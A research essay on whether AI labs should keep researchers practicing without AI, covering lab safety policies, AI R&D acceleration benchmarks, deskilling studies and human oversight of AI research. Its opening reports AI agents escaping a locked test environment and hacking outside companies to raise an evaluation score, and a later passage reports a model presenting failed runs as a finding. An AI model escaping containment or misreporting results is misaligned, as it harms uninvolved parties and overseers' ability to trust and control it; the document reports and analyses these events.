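The two labs in the table count only their own gains and losses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The case shows how a failure inside one lab's research can harm companies that had no part in it, though Axios does not trace the escape to faded skills.

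Suppose each lab that practices spares outsiders harm worth 10. In the top row of the table, where a lab gains only 2 from its own practice, the two labs together lose 2 if both practice, while outsiders gain 20. Practice by both labs therefore produces a net gain of 18. But the labs have no collective action problem between themselves, and an agreement would not help, because neither values the other's practice enough to practice in return.

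Making the labs bear more of the harm would help. If each had to bear 6 of the 10, its gain from practice would rise from 2 to 8, and it would practice whatever its rival did. A lab already bears some of the harm through its reputation and interruptions to its work. Axios reports that the break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, at least once the harm has happened.

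### What labs have done under pressure

Labs have said much more about pausing than about practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had adequate protections. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company will not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

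Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

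In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to put in place. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided no lab's safety promises were worth much.

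Anthropic did keep some conditional promises. It said that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model able to double the pace of AI progress, it would delay its own until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay such a model if all competitors near that level had strong protections that it had not yet matched. One would expect these terms from a company willing to accept a burden as long as its rivals accept it too, or are too far behind to benefit.

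In July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made a similar argument in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers. In the text that thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort.

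A pause would set a lab back far more than practice would. A lab that stopped all research for three months would lose about as much time as one that spent 5% of its hours on unproductive exercises for five years. It would also lose that time all at once, and its rivals could see that it had stopped. Labs' refusal to pause alone is therefore weak evidence that practicing alone would set them back too far.

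Labs have adopted cheaper measures without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic says that it adopted an earlier set of safeguards unilaterally "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies installed similar filters. But a lab can advertise a framework or a filter to customers and governments, and it would find it harder to show them that its researchers have stayed in practice.

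If a lab skips unassisted practice that takes at most 18 days a year, its leaders may not believe that it works. The plans Anthropic listed in February for AI able to automate research included logging all its critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems. They did not include maintaining researchers' own skills.

Another of Anthropic's promises could still apply to practice. The company said it would make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if the measure greatly reduced the main risks and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it has revised the policy at least three times since. Practice would easily meet the cost condition. But Anthropic asked for strong evidence of a large reduction in risk, and a competitor would first have to measure how many more errors its researchers catch when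 they practice.

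## How fast AI is overtaking the skills being practiced

A lab that expects AI to take over a skill within a year has little reason to fund unassisted practice in it, whatever its rivals do. Several recent tests provide evidence about that expectation, but they measure different parts of a researcher's job. AI is not overtaking researchers at the same speed in writing code, running experiments, choosing which experiments to run and recognizing which findings matter.

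### Writing code and running experiments

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of AI-assisted programming in early 2025. It recruited 16 developers, who had worked on the open-source projects in the study for about five years on average, and gave them 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI, so working without it at that time did not reduce their output.

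The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened still matters, because labs often ask their own staff how much AI helps. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A lab that asks its researchers how much an afternoon without AI would slow their work may also get a poor estimate.

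METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarizes data from when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither figure differed clearly from zero. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks.

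A voluntary practice scheme at a lab would probably have the same problem. METR's developers were paid, but they still held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. They may still have been able to do them, but seen no point in spending five hours on a task that takes one with AI. But a researcher who chooses her own practice tasks will tend to choose those where AI helps least, and these may not be the ones on which her skill is fading.

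By November, METR had found a way to measure AI's effect without an unassisted group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the change of model alone. The pilot covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success. The design also cannot show how well anyone would have done without AI, which is the comparison that matters most for practice.

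AI can now often beat experts at improving code that already works. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to modify working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks.

Agents can also run whole machine-learning projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. The agent chooses the type of model, finds the data, rents the machines, trains the model and submits the result. The stronger agents reliably got better results with more money, so they were managing a budget as well as writing code. In 28% of attempts, agents trained new parts for an existing model or a new model from scratch.

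The objection that practice is wasted therefore looks strong for producing code or keeping a run going. It is mostly too late for a research engineer to stay faster than the model by practicing these skills. However, none of these tests measures whether writing code helps her check code.

### How much faster one lab is moving

The strongest evidence on the overall pace comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

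METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

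Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

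Practicing for one hour in twenty would delay research by at most 18 days a year, but at the doubled pace, those 18 days hold as much progress as 36 did before. The faster pace also shortens the useful life of any skill that AI is about to overtake. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, so its estimate measures how fast AI is taking over such tasks, not how much of a researcher's work consists of them.

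### Choosing experiments

Many people expected researchers to keep deciding what to try after AI had taken over the coding. The ability to make these decisions is often called research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn split it into three parts: picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. Their paper *TasteVal* (2026) tested the last two by giving people and models the same eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts.

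The researcher, either a person or a model, described each experiment in words but wrote no code for it. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment and reported back. Each run ended after 40 hours of use on one high-end chip or after five days, whichever came first. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field first and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

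Each model was scored by the computing time it needed. If the best expert reached a result in 40 hours and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

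This is the most serious evidence against the idea that a lab can let coding skills lapse and have people concentrate on choosing experiments. Poor human programming can't explain the result, because the experts did no programming.

However, this result reflects speed more than quality. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored how much computing time each run had used, they found that the measure had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching about the level of a good expert's final result, while their own final results have improved at a steadier rate.

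After each experiment, the models also got a quick and reliable score showing whether they had improved, which researchers at a lab often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore rewrote four problems more vaguely and withheld the scoring rule and the scores. The multiplier of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, a drop of this size could be chance, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores. Even so, without scores, Opus 5.0 may have fallen from slightly ahead of the best experts to behind them.

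In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could have reported chance variation as an improvement.

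This test does not show that people are better than the models at coming up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none that contained a truly new component, and none of the experts' submissions contained one either. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent anything.

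TasteVal does not test whether people or models can pick a problem worth solving, but a separate benchmark called TASTE comes closer. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had experienced researchers establish which proposal in each pair was better. Other researchers agreed with those verdicts an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The human lead is real but hard to interpret, because the researchers' first, separate ratings had agreed little more often than chance. They agreed more after they had discussed the proposals and dropped the ratings they felt unsure about. It is hard to practice a skill that experts can barely recognize in one another, and hard to show that AI has overtaken it.

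### Recognizing the finding that matters

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work its own employees do. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt at each task, no help, and roughly the information a new employee would get.

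In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against concluding that the work is two-thirds automated, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Models did best at coding and data analysis and worst where the task required judgment.

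One failure is close to what a lab would worry about. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these blanks as an important finding about what the models could not do. The code ran and the numbers were correct, but a reader who had set up such experiments would probably have asked why so many answers were missing.

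*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. Again, none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

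That preference makes it harder to solve the problem by ordering many attempts from a model and keeping the best. A model's attempt in TasteVal costs about a thirtieth of an expert's, so a lab could buy 30 for the price of one expert attempt, but someone has to recognize the best one. If models favor their own work over better work, the lab still needs a person who can tell the difference, or at least a judge with different faults.

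The two groups' results are more compatible than they first appear. A model can choose experiments more efficiently than an expert when someone has already decided what counts as a better result. Epoch's tasks left more of that decision to the model. So AI is overtaking people at finding ways to improve a known score, while people still seem to be better at judging whether to trust the score or a surprising result. Finding planted errors and redoing analyses from raw data give more practice in that judgment than writing code does.

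Epoch's results make AI look somewhat weaker than it is, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the ones that remain. In November, two Claude models also did as well as a paid contractor at analyzing a data center, though not as well as Epoch's staff. Epoch is also a small research group with its own house style, so a cluttered chart that it would reject is weak evidence of how models would do on a lab's training runs.

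Scores on other tests of finished work are also low, but they are rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when its test of freelance projects came out, the best agent could complete 2.5% of them to a standard a paying client would accept, and that Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence on another Epoch test that AI cannot yet do so. That may change, which matters to a lab deciding what its staff should practice for the next two years.

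### Whether anyone can say what will matter in two years

Both sides of the dispute rely on forecasts. Opponents of practice assume that a skill will soon be useless, and supporters often assume that judgment will stay valuable longer than coding. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how accurate people's AI forecasts had been over the previous 18 months.

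Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

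People who study AI research did not foresee the acceleration at Anthropic either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

TasteVal's trend lines show how extending a past trend could mislead a lab planning what to practice. If a lab had extended the December 2025 trend, a doubling every 14 months, it would have expected the best model of late September 2026 to choose experiments about 0.4 times as efficiently as a top expert. It might sensibly have told its researchers to practice experimental design instead of coding. The best model at that point was actually 2.3 times as efficient as a top expert at choosing experiments.

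Predicting two years further ahead is no easier. At the old rate, the best model would be about 7.5 times as efficient as the experts, and at the new rate about 590 times. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A single new benchmark shifted the date by more than a year and a half, most of the period a practice program would have to plan for.

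Todd found that most people had predicted slower progress than occurred, so a lab that takes their record seriously should expect AI to overtake a given skill sooner than usually forecast. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed cases in which AI passed human experts and found that it had often gone from well below them to matching or beating them in one to two years. At the extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, the work that a two-year training program prepares beginners for would be gone before they finished.

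But Todd scored forecasts of what AI would be able to do and how much money it would make, not of when people would stop needing a skill. In TasteVal, models surpassed the experts while still skipping the repeat runs needed to check whether an improvement was real. Someone who had correctly predicted that models would surpass the experts could easily have concluded that nobody would need to know about repeat runs.

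A lab can also stop unnecessary practice more easily than it can recover a skill it has lost. A lab that practices a skill for a year and then finds the skill is no longer needed can stop the next week, having lost at most 5% of a year's output. Recovering a lost skill may take years, at least at the rate of learning that Caosun and Aral assumed.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a one in four chance that it will still need its researchers' ability to catch errors in two years. Practicing for those two years would reduce its output by at most a tenth of a year's work. If practice fully preserves the ability, and the ability is worth nothing in the meantime, practice is worthwhile when lacking the ability at the time it's needed would make the lab lose more than 40% of a year's output, or about five months of work. Building a new model on a false result might do that much damage. If the chance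 is only one in twenty, the loss would have to exceed two years of output, and most labs could reasonably skip practice. The leaders who would make this decision belong to the one group in Todd's comparison that expected AI to progress slightly faster than it did, so they may underestimate the chance that the ability will still be needed.

Since the forecasts are this poor, a lab has reason not to commit to practicing any one skill for long. Every few months, it could give its researchers and its newest model the same flawed experiments and compare which flaws each finds. It could then spend practice hours on the kinds of error that people still catch and the model misses, and drop an exercise once the model reliably does better. With these tests, the imaginary lab of December 2025 would have learned within a few months that its bet on experimental design was going wrong.

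## Does unused skill fade, and does practice keep it? Trials and clinical records

The case for practice assumes that researchers' skills fade while AI does the work and that practice maintains them. The economic models also assumed both. Experiments with programmers, doctors and members of the public now provide some evidence on the first assumption and less on the second.

People may do badly without AI because they have forgotten how to do a task, never learned it, or no longer try as hard. The cause matters to a lab because an experienced researcher who has stopped trying as hard might recover in an afternoon, while a beginner who never learned to spot a bad experiment could need years.

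### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

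The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing those errors themselves.

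The AI group in this trial failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing an old one. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience the people without AI scored higher on average. AI researchers take up new tools and training methods all the time, so an experienced researcher who lets AI handle each new one could keep her old skills and still not understand her lab's current experiments.

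The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the task. The assistant was a 2024 chatbot that people had to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people knowing even less, because they need less from the user, but they did not test this.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of those told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after a stricter warning. They then switched to another recruiting service and checked recordings of participants' screens. The participants were paid strangers with no reason to care about Trio, and researchers may behave better. Still, the pilots support Fudenberg and Levine's case for relying on rules rather than good intentions.

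### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

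That comparison was somewhat unfair. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand, without AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been chance. The differences were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. People who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

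The AI group had probably become less willing to make an effort, since hardly anyone forgets how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take. Their participants also got the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist, and much less than a researcher who cares about her result.

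Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect they found might wear off within the hour. They cite one trial with a longer-lasting effect, Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse. But those students were learning new material, so they may never have learned it properly.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the centers used it only on some days.

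Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill.

It is much less clear whether they lost it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, and the patients examined later were slightly younger and more often male. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower among the later patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain.

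Zhou also objects that the study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. The missing times matter more because the doctors had become busier. Poland had suspended its screening program, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the workload alone could have lowered detection. Hurried doctors might have withdrawn the camera faster, but readers can't check this without the times.

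Some critics add that two other measures did not clearly change, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result, though it could be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06, but the doctors found so few of these that the data are also consistent with a fall of nearly half.

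A figure from Budzyń and colleagues' supplementary analysis is harder to reconcile with the deskilling explanation. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had the tool. Either the doctors had worsened by more than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as a change in patients or workload, had lowered detection on all days.

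Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who get AI prompts may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

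### What happened when the AI was taken away

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence on doctors' skills after exposure to AI, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial published in June, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

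| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool, but afterwards they found about as much as they had at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The trial showed no lasting loss or gain in skill.

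The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the doctors in Norway had lost the tool permanently. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using AI. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors had changed a habit, since someone who expects a prompt on most days may look less carefully on the others.

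A lab that set aside Friday afternoons for unassisted practice would be in the same position as the Polish clinics, because its researchers would go back to their AI tools on Monday.

However, the Norwegian result is not strong evidence that experts are safe from losing skill. The tool did not help the experienced doctors, and some may have paid little attention to it, so they would have had no reason to get worse. For these doctors, the trial's margin of error runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower odds falls just outside that range, but a smaller decline would fit both studies.

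Over longer periods, people can forget skills they don't use. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, and the accountants had gone far longer without practice than any lab's researchers have so far.

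### How much practice is enough

The Polish doctors' detection without AI fell after the AI was introduced, even though they still did 47% of their examinations without it. That share is more than nine times the 5% of working hours used as an example earlier.

At the yearly rate of skill loss in an example from Caosun and Aral's model, someone who did 53% of her work with AI would lose less than 4% of her skill in three months, whereas the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 21%. If AI caused that fall, either skill fades far faster than in the example or the doctors' habits changed, which the model doesn't include. A change of habit seems more likely for doctors with decades of experience.

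It may also matter that unassisted colonoscopy gives doctors little feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel, whereas the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial got an error message when they went wrong. Bainbridge's standard for practice requires feedback as well as use, so the programmers' work met it but the doctors' may not have. Much AI research also gives little feedback on overlooked errors. Planted errors would supply this feedback, because the colleague who planted them can tell a researcher which ones they missed.

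Evidence from airlines also suggests that the kind of practice matters. In 2010, Michael Gillen reported on a test of 30 airline pilots, who scored below standard even though most said they often flew by hand. Perhaps they flew by hand less than they thought, or did so only when it was easy. Without earlier scores for the same pilots, the test cannot show that they had once been better.

Casner and colleagues (2014) studied which flying skills decline most with automation. As Margondai and colleagues summarize it, pilots' hand control held up fairly well, but they got worse at keeping track of their situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. If researchers are similar, having them write code by hand would mostly exercise skills they would keep anyway, whereas having them diagnose strange results would exercise skills closer to those the pilots lost.

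Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling routine work or simulation with the AI turned off, and recording separately how well people do with and without it. They did not test whether this works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." None of the studies described here compared different amounts of practice, so a lab cannot use them to justify choosing 5% of working hours over 2% or 20%.

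### Using AI without ceasing to think

People might not need to give up AI to stay skilled. Shen and Tamkin, who did the work at Anthropic, watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who used AI into six groups by how they had used it. Anthropic published the results for each group.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
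| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI, and finished about two minutes sooner. The other 12 averaged 33%. People who copied the AI's code out by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. Trying to understand the code seems to have mattered more than typing it.

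However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able. Anthropic says the results do not show that the way people used AI caused the difference.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. After the AI was removed, people who had asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had the assistant. But participants who had the assistant and said they ignored it solved 89%. They had worked alone, as the comparison group had, so at least part of their lead must come from differences between the people themselves. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so the pattern can be misleading.

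A fairer test would randomly assign the kind of help people get. Liu and colleagues cite such a trial, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. The students later did worse without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

Some AI tools leave much of the thinking to the user. The colonoscopy tool marks a spot, but the doctor still has to look at it and decide what it is. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* compared three new doctors who had trained with such a tool and three who had trained without it, over the first 1,000 examinations that each then did without AI. The doctors trained with AI did better. In groups this small, one gifted doctor could account for the difference, but the result is still some evidence against requiring all beginners to learn without AI.

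Margondai and colleagues cite similar evidence from older reviews covering more than 100 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator, unlike a language model, leaves the student to work out what to calculate.

### Whether engaged use costs less

Engaged use of AI probably sacrifices less output per hour than unassisted practice, as people often assume. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engaged users took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had the assistant write everything, so their output per hour was 11% to 19% lower. If AI multiplies a researcher's output by four, an hour without it produces 75% less than an hour with it.

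But a lab would usually ask for engaged use all week and for unassisted practice only now and then. At that multiple, working without AI for 5% of the week reduces output by 3.8%. Engaged use all week would reduce it by three to five times as much.

The groups were tiny, and agents may change these figures. Suppose an agent does an hour of a researcher's work in six minutes, and she needs another six to understand it. Engaged use then halves her output, because each task takes twelve minutes instead of six. As agents get faster, understanding the work takes up a larger share of the total time. But a lab that wants its people to check AI's work needs them to spend much of that time anyway.

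Engaged use is also hard to keep up. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly for answers, and 27% for hints or clarification. Four of Shen and Tamkin's programmers started by asking questions but handed all the coding to the assistant within their 35 minutes. A researcher with a deadline and a far better tool would be under more pressure to do the same.

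Her manager might not notice, because the work could look the same either way. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied this problem among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete with nothing to stop them from using AI. Yao linked them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to help them practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing. Yao did not assign anyone to either way of using AI, so other differences between the programmers could play a part. But the patterns give a lab that relies on engaged use another reason to run the periodic tests without AI that Caosun and Aral recommend.

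### What a lab could find out for itself

None of these studies tested AI researchers. Shen and Tamkin's trial is closest to a lab's daily work, since research engineers often have to learn new libraries. It supports letting people struggle with a new tool before AI takes over. The evidence that experienced researchers would lose their judgment is much weaker. It comes from doctors looking for growths on a screen, and the two main studies had conflicting results.

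A large lab has enough researchers to run its own trial. It could randomly assign them to regular practice, engaged use, or carrying on as usual, then give them all the same flawed experiments to examine without AI. Suppose practice raised the share of flaws caught from 40% to 60%, as in the invented example of the team with 20 hidden errors. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the lab would need about 100 judgments from each group. If each researcher examined ten experiments, each group would need at least ten people, and 20 would be safer because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

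That makes about 60 researchers in all. The trial would have to last months rather than an hour, and the lab would need to turn off the practice group's AI tools during their sessions.

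## Can people check research they no longer do?

A trial like that would show whether practice helps researchers find flaws, but not whether a lab needs people to find them. The oversight argument for practice has four premises:

1. Labs decide whether a model is safe by judging research, and AI produces a growing share of that research.
2. Some of this judging cannot be automated or left to AI.
3. People need skill to do that part well.
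4. They keep the skill only by practicing.

If any of these is false, oversight gives a lab no reason to set aside hours for practice. There is good evidence that labs still rely on human judgment, but much less evidence that practice would improve it.

### How a lab decides that a model is safe

Nobody can safely test a model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so labs study substitutes, such as how honestly it answers test questions or how it behaves in staged scenarios. Someone then judges what the results imply. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, call this judgment an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

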